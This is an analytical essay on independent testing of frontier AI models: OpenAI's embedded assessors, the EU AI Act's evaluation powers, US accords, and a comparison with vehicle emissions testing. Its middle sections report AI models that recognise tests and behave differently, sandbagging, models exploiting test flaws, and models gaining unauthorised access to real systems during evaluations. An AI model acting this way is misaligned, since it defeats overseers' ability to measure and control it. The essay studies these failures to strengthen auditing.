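In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In November, OpenAI announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

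Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its access in unusual detail, and says this access is not comparable to an employee's. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may examine a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and a selection of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the individual assessors and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for the computing. Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. The full findings go to a safety committee of the board of OpenAI's parent foundation.

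The other assessors have different arrangements, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out:

- Apollo has a team of six for four months and will publish two reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. It sets its own priorities within that run.
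- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

Critics told NPR that the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. It also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask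 to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen access over time.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than the missing messages. OpenAI says these first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so some of the most relevant findings could reach only the board committee.

Control over publication can also affect small details. When METR (2025) reviewed how OpenAI had tested an open model, it originally mentioned differences between a published paper and an earlier draft to show how OpenAI had responded to a recommendation about its risk thresholds. OpenAI considers drafts confidential, so it asked METR to remove the reference. METR disclosed the edit and its conclusions didn't change, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had handled the recommendation.

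### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

OpenAI asked METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published its report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

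Chan (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company told him verbally that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR" was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Wang said OpenAI instead accused her of accessing an executive's email, using permissions it had given her for recruiting and that she had asked to have removed.

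In a joint letter, the three denied leaking to the press and said they feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work. OpenAI has published no specific evidence, so outsiders can't tell whose account is right. Whatever the true reason, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking frankly to assessors, though a company may have good reasons to punish careless handling of secrets, even when the recipient is an auditor.

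OpenAI did include METR in the November pilot, so the worst outcome feared in the letter has not happened. The restrictions on conversations with employees are closer to what the three warned about.

### The European Commission's power to evaluate

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act (2024) lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, one that can do many tasks. The Commission can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including the source code, and it can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. Under other articles, it can require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

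The Act made these powers available from 2 August 2026. The Commission can use Article 92 to judge compliance when the documents it has requested aren't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to test a minimum number of models, though European law sets such a minimum for cars.

A voluntary code of practice, published in 2025, covers routine testing. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while so few evaluators exist, but a developer has some influence over whether it finds one, because it can make the job more or less attractive. Developers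 choose the evaluator, much as European carmakers choose a technical service.

The Act treats "high-risk" systems separately, based on their use. For most of the listed uses, such as screening job applicants, the provider assesses its own system. An outside body must assess some biometric systems if the provider hasn't fully applied the official standards. AI that is a safety component of a product such as a medical device goes through that product's existing approval process, which often involves an outside laboratory. An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as *The National Law Review* reported that month.

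### American state laws and the White House accord

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in their risk assessments. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Neither law sets up routine re-testing by the state. A false statement about a test could be an offence, but the state would first have to discover that it was false.

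Virginia ordered a study of licensed private verifiers in April 2026, and Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. Fathom campaigns for this approach, and its chief executive is Freedman, Hadfield's co-author.

Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that the federal government has so far preferred agreements with companies to regulation. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. In December they agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and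 will "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then.

Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no deadline requires the auditors to finish anything. A company could meet the December commitment by signing a contract. Each company also hires its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

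### Proposals for compulsory testing

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a discussion draft under which CAISI would license private verifiers to examine frontier models using their own methods. If a verifier found an imminent threat, it would notify the US attorney general and the attorneys general of participating states, who could ask a court to intervene. The FRONTIER Act, which Freedman and Hadfield described in August as a bipartisan proposal in Congress, would also create licensed verifiers. It is unclear how far the Act has progressed since then.

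By Fathom's account, Anthropic wants the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, while OpenAI would give the government only an advisory role. OpenAI would also let each developer hire its own auditor. Anthropic has proposed pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, which is closer to the Gujarat experiment, where auditors were assigned and paid from a central fund.

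Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for laws requiring outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and for a government power to block risky training. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture happens when established companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by supporting rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

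The objection has some force because the same assessment cost would burden a small developer more than a large one. If an assessment cost $5 million, it would equal 0.1% of annual revenue for a company earning $5 billion, but half for one earning $10 million. Exempting small developers would solve that problem, and California already reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But an exemption wouldn't stop the largest companies from influencing what the tests measure or who runs them.

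International commitments are even weaker. In the Paris Call of November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call set no deadlines and that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

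### Who can re-run a developer's test?

| Arrangement | Who chooses the tests? | Who pays? | Who may publish? | What follows a bad result? | Can a regulator re-run the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own tests | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer applies its own policy | Only through one of the arrangements below |
| UK and US institutes | Institute, within the agreed access | Government | Depends on the agreement | Developer decides | Yes, if the developer cooperates |
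| METR at Anthropic | METR, within the agreed scope | Unclear | METR, after redactions | Developer decides | No regulator takes part |
| Embedded assessors at OpenAI | Assessor, within a scope agreed with OpenAI | Transluce takes no fee, but OpenAI pays for its computing | Assessor, after redactions | Developer decides | No regulator takes part |
| White House accord | Not specified | Presumably the company | Not specified | Board committee reviews compliance | No |
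| Article 92 of the AI Act | Commission | Commission | Commission, within confidentiality rules | Orders to reduce risk, restriction, withdrawal or fines | Yes |

The institutes and the METR team can examine a model before release, when a developer can still change it easily. The Commission's power is closest to the EPA's, because a developer can't lawfully refuse. But the AI Act contains no standard capability test that the Commission could repeat, as the EPA does with its own standard test, so the Commission would have to reconstruct the developer's test.

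Replicating test results can be difficult even with full cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum says it may require a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. The Forum uses "confirmatory" for reviews of methods and reasoning as well as for repeated tests, so an assessor can "confirm" a result without running the model. When assessors do repeat tests, they usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

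The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Suppose a model succeeds in 45% of its attempts at a dangerous task, and the developer and the Commission each run 50 attempts. Their results would differ by ten percentage points or more over a third of the time, even if both were honest and used identical methods. One could report 42% and the other 52%, on either side of a 50% threshold. Running more attempts would narrow the gap but require more money and computing time.

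Some of the most important claims don't come from a repeatable test. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies rarely make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. METR and Anthropic, for example, disagreed about how to interpret internal evidence about the speed of research. The Commission could demand documents about such a judgement, but it would need experts who could form their own judgement.

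## Which lessons from vehicles and aircraft carry over to AI models?

If an assessor repeats a developer's test exactly, both can get misleading results from a model that detects the test, just as the EPA did from cars with Volkswagen's software. AI testing shares three other weaknesses with car testing. The tested version may differ from the one in use, the result may depend on inputs that the developer supplies, and the developer may choose or pay the tester. Experience with cars is a good guide to designing checks on AI models but a poorer guide to deterrence, because a model can cheat without anyone intending it to, and developers sometimes gain from low scores as well as high ones.

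### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, is now very common. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (AISI is the UK AI Security Institute, and an alignment evaluation tests how a model chooses to behave, not what it is able to do.)

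A model's suspicion that it is being tested distorts the result only if it changes the model's behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that such awareness has already influenced some alignment evaluations. Anthropic's analysis of Mythos 5.2's internal workings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But the company said little about how the choices changed, according to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026).

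*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of its attempts at a single task, but in only 7% when the instructions mentioned a test. The previous version's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. These results are very tentative.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a more reassuring result. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reasons to think that high scores might block its release or lead OpenAI to remove the ability being tested. The model still answered almost every question correctly, although its written reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 52% of samples.

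Volkswagen's engineers had to write their defeat device, but a model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. *AI Deception* (2023) describes an experimenter who wanted simple digital agents to reproduce slowly. The agents learned to reproduce slowly during evaluations and quickly the rest of the time.

A developer can't remove a behaviour it doesn't know about, though a fine can give it a reason to look for one. The legal definition of a defeat device is also a poor template for AI. The High Court in London required that a device be intended to improve the test result, and a behaviour that a model learned in training might not qualify. A rule for AI would have to cover any large difference between behaviour in tests and in use, whatever its cause.

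The remedy for defeat devices carries over better to AI models. The EPA caught other rigged cars with tests their software didn't recognise, and AI developers can build similar tests from real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past ChatGPT conversations, deleting the old model's final answer and having the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and almost 100% of traditional tests.

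OpenAI then compared its predictions with what happened after release. For a bad behaviour that occurred ten times in 100,000 messages, a typical prediction was about 7 or 15, though some were wrong by a factor of ten.

Like Europe's on-road test, this method mostly covers ordinary conditions. It can't measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, and serious requests for help with a biological weapon may be rarer than that. Developers also control access to the conversations. When OpenAI used a public collection of 100,000 conversations instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the results could still be useful to an outside assessor.

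Assessors can also read the reasoning that many models write before they answer. A car's software keeps no such record of why it switched modes. However, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

### Which version did the assessor test?

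AI developers often submit early versions of their models for testing, much as carmakers used to submit handmade prototypes. METR (2026) examined an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the model's release. If a developer keeps training a model after the assessment, the released version may be more capable than the one tested.

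The tested model's safeguards may also differ from the released model's. Assessors often test a model with its safeguards lowered, to see what it could do for someone who got around them. The public gets the model with its safeguards on, so a reader needs results from both settings. Most AI companies reported results from only one, according to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*.

In one respect, an AI model is easier to re-test than a car or an aircraft, because the developer can supply an exact copy. Two assessors can test the same model on the same day, whereas the FAA's and Boeing's inspectors had to compare findings from different aircraft. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes using statistical signatures to check that the model an auditor examined is the one the developer deployed.

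But AI products change faster than cars. A developer can update a model or connect it to new tools within days, so Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the main assumptions behind them stop being true. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes tying each finding to a particular use. For example, if a company uses one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants, perhaps only the screening needs an outside check.

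### Tools, prompts and computing budget

The EPA's tests of Hyundai and Kia cars gave inflated results because the agency set its rollers with the companies' own road-load figures. The closest counterpart to those figures in AI testing is elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and prompting testers use to bring out what a model can do. A model may fail a long task only because the software around it doesn't preserve what it learned in earlier steps.

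Computing budget matters just as much. OpenAI reports that in AISI's tests of hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. A relative increase of 59% would raise a score of 35% to about 56%, so the same model would be well below a 50% threshold on the small budget and above it on the large one.

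The comparison with cars is limited because a model has no single true score equivalent to a car's road load, which an engineer can measure on a track. A determined attacker can draw out more of a model's capability by spending more money or building better tools. An assessor can therefore show that a developer's figure is too low, but not that its own is the highest possible. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities that doesn't say how they were elicited is a claim about only one test configuration.

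### Low scores can be profitable

A carmaker nearly always wants its emissions figure to be low. An AI developer wants high scores when it advertises a model, but it may prefer low scores on tests where crossing a threshold would oblige it to add safeguards or delay a release. It can get both without misreporting anything, by using its best tools for a coding benchmark and a basic set-up for a test of weapons knowledge, where weaker elicitation makes the model look safer.

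Careless testing therefore helps the developer, because a rushed or clumsy test usually lowers the score. Errors in the developer's favor are thus weaker evidence of gaming than errors in a carmaker's favor. An assessor could learn more by comparing the tools and budget a developer used for its advertised scores with those it used for its safety tests, since a large difference would need an explanation.

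There is reasonable evidence of weak elicitation, though much of it dates from 2025. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* accused OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of underestimating their models in this way, and of publishing too little for outsiders to judge by how much. According to *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, but seemed to have under-elicited the model on at least one test.

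Developers can also explain away a high score. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, yet OpenAI placed it just below the high-risk threshold without saying what result would have put it above.

None of this shows that the developers meant to get low scores. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that testing before release sometimes happens under severe time pressure. But competition could lead to low scores even if no one intends them. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) warns that as long as testing is voluntary, a race could discourage companies from adopting strong methods.

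Deliberate falsification is different, because it means reporting a score that the test didn't produce. There seems to be no documented case of a leading AI developer doing this with a dangerous-capability test. This is only slightly reassuring, because outsiders can rarely repeat these tests, and Daihatsu's falsified safety tests went undetected for decades. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 25% for third-party replication, because the framework promised outside evaluation only if OpenAI thought it necessary and if it was "available and feasible".

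### Testers who need the developer's permission

In Gujarat, auditors became more honest when plants stopped choosing and paying them and other people re-checked their readings. Changing who pays might achieve less in AI, because even an unpaid assessor needs the developer's permission to test the next model. METR evaluated Mythos 5.2 without payment, but Anthropic could still review and edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. A legal right of access that the developer can't withdraw would probably protect an assessor's independence better than only changing who pays.

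Random assignment would also be harder than in Gujarat, because only a few groups can test a frontier model for biological or hacking risks.

Independent assessors also need to be able to talk freely with an AI developer's staff, who, like Boeing's, are the people most likely to know about a weakness. Assessors without that access will miss things that re-running the test won't reveal.

### Re-testing a score near the threshold

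Suppose a developer reports that its model completed 42% of 200 dangerous tasks, against a threshold of 50%. An assessor gives the same model 200 fresh tasks of the same kind, and it completes 52%. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance, is

√(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.05

or about 5 percentage points. The gap is 10 points, so z, the gap divided by its standard error, is about 2. If both tests measured the same ability equally well, a gap at least this large would occur about 4% of the time. An assessor who checked 20 honest results would expect to find roughly one.

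This is fairly good evidence that the two tests differed in some way, but much weaker evidence that the model is over the threshold, because a model with a true success rate of 48% would score 52% or more about 14% of the time.

The assessor can look for the cause by running its own tools on the developer's tasks and the developer's tools on the fresh tasks. If the model scores about 52% on both sets of tasks with the assessor's tools and about 42% with the developer's, the developer probably under-elicited the model. If the model scores higher on the fresh tasks with either party's tools, those tasks were probably easier. If the model scores 52% when the assessor runs the developer's tools on the developer's tasks, the original report was probably wrong, whether through error or falsification. Memorised answers are an unlikely explanation, since they would have raised the developer's score.

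Running the same 200 tasks again averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't correct for a set of tasks that happens to be unusually hard. Adding new tasks reduces both sources of error. With 800 tasks on each side, the standard error would fall to 2.5 points, and the same gap would give a z of 4.

A regulator must also decide how much tolerance to allow. The table shows how often three rules would give the wrong result in a single test of 200 tasks.

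| Score at which obligations begin | Model with a true rate of 45% faces them unnecessarily | Model with a true rate of 55% escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 9% | 7% |
| 56% or more, so the developer gets the benefit of the doubt | 0.1% | 58% |
| More than 44%, so the public gets the benefit of the doubt | 58% | 0.1% |

When the EPA re-tests a car, its result replaces the manufacturer's. For AI models, there is a good argument for using the higher of the two results, because a genuine success proves that the model can do the task, while a failure may only mean that the test was weak. But a model can also appear to succeed by exploiting a flaw in the test. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take people about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers excluded such cases.

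Using the higher of two results also increases false alarms. A model with a true rate of 45% would have a 17% chance of reaching 50% in at least one of two tests, compared with 9% in a single test. A reasonable compromise would be to apply the extra safeguards provisionally while the assessor runs more tasks. The developer would then have a reason to help settle the question quickly. In vehicle safety, by contrast, manufacturers can keep selling a car while they dispute a failed test.

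At present the developer usually resolves the doubt itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and released the general-access version with the same biological safeguards as before. The company's *Risk Report* (2026) says it had also just updated that threshold and another.

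### Proposals for outside assessment

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length and cost | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
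| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware |
| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

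Level 2 is the closest to the EPA's confirmatory testing, because auditors reproduce a sample of the developer's own evaluations. They also look for sandbagging, where the model deliberately underperforms. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must provide the money. Level 4 borrows from arms control and includes unannounced inspections and checks on the computing hardware. Brundage and colleagues suggest that level 4 could one day be used to verify an AI agreement between the United States and China.

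They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought level 1 was already achievable, level 2 would be achievable by the middle of the year, and the higher levels might be possible in 2027 with enough investment. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they have an interest in demand for audits. But they acknowledge that a level 1 audit, the cheapest kind, could easily overlook under-elicitation near a threshold, where a developer has the most to gain from it.

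The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of confirmatory assessment that developers may choose to commission:

- Replication repeats the developer's tests. It can expose coding mistakes or a score that depends on small changes in wording, but the same flawed test would probably mislead the assessor too.
- A methodology review asks whether a test measures the right thing, such as whether a hacking puzzle reflects real attacks. A review like this might have caught the gentle European test cycle, but it can't catch errors that occur while a test is running.
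- A holistic review checks whether the safety conclusion follows from the evidence. It might have questioned Boeing's assumption that pilots would react within four seconds. But the documents show what a developer intended to do, which may not be what it did.

OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 is mostly about what assessors should report. They should say whether they are estimating the most a model can do, comparing models or testing safeguards, and disclose the tools, budget and number of attempts. If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, they should call the result a lower bound. OpenAI calls avoidable under-elicitation "a measurement failure", which is a useful standard for developers too.

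The guidance doesn't cover who should choose or pay the assessor. OpenAI asks assessors to run at least a baseline test with Codex, its own coding agent, and advises them on elicitation. This should prevent some weak tests, but an assessor who used only OpenAI's tools would again depend on the developer's inputs. AISI's testers built their own tools to attack GPT-5.5's safeguards and found a method that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied.

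### Are outside tests safe and practical?

Outside testing can be dangerous. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had gone beyond the intended limits of tests at two external partners. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four occurred in tests built by one partner, which had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet.

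AISI had an incident of its own and paused its riskiest hacking tests. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after restricting internet access, adding live monitoring and reassessing its test design.

These incidents are a good reason to require strict security from assessors, but not to leave testing to developers, since OpenAI's models also escaped from one of OpenAI's own tests. Outside scrutiny also helped uncover one of the Anthropic cases. Anthropic's first search had missed it, and staff found the transcripts while preparing material to share with METR.

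Developers also worry that trade secrets will leak. Assessors can work at the developer's offices or on monitored computers, much as companies let potential buyers inspect confidential records. Secure computing environments could protect both sides by hiding the model's details from the assessor and the test questions from the developer. Anthropic and AISI have tried this, but so far only with small systems that weren't in commercial use.

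For AI companies that earn billions of dollars a year, the delay an audit causes is a bigger problem than its price. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 about ten weeks after Mythos 5.1, so an audit lasting several months could finish after the model was out of date. Auditors could instead examine a company's procedures throughout the year and re-test only a sample of each model's results, concentrating on those near a threshold. The EPA has similarly long re-tested only a fraction of car designs.

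The shortage of experts is harder to solve, and rules on independence make it worse if they require assessors to wait before moving to or from a developer, because fewer qualified people will be available. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit organisations form consortia and hire specialists as subcontractors. Governments could supply experts on classified subjects such as weapons. Even so, good audits of every frontier model may not be possible for some time, which is another reason to start with the results that matter most.

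Critics can also argue that it is too early to regulate because nobody agrees on how to test. The Forum says the lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare. Settling on a test too soon can do lasting harm, as the EPA learned from its 50,000-mile durability drive.

But some standards don't require settled science. STREAM, for example, is a checklist of what developers should disclose about their evaluations. It was drawn up with experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Lawmakers could also decide who selects the assessor, who pays and which safeguards apply during a dispute, while leaving the test methods open to revision.
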